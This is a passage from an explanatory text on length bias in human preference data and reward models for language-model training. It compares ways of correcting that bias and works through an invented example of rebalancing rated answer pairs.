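| Fitting the bias | Extra reward-model training | Their choices contain enough evidence of quality apart from length | A justified preference for longer answers |
| Length penalty | Tuning one number | Each extra token adds the same bias | Hedging and factual accuracy |
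| Stated length limits | Automatic relabeling of old pairs | Their choices still hold when both answers fit the limit | Possibly the default length |

The right correction depends on where the bias enters. If raters choose padded answers even when nothing else differs, rewriting the guidelines addresses the cause, while the other methods can't separate the longer answers that deserved to win from those that didn't. If raters judge such pairs well but the reward model favors length more than they do, as Stiennon and colleagues found with edited summaries, changing the reward model would help more than improving the guidelines.

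Correcting for length after giving raters a length rule can undo the rule's effect. In the earlier invented example, a rule that gave ties to the shorter answer lowered the longer answer's share of wins to 40.6%. Balancing 1,000 of those pairs would drop at least 188 of the shorter answer's 594 wins and bring the share back to 50%. The developer would have paid raters to apply the rule and then deleted many of the choices it produced. A regression that corrects for length bias would also remove the new preference for brevity.

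The developer could instead have careful reviewers judge a sample of pairs from each bucket and estimate how often the longer answer deserves to win. The developer would then drop pairs only until the data matched that share.
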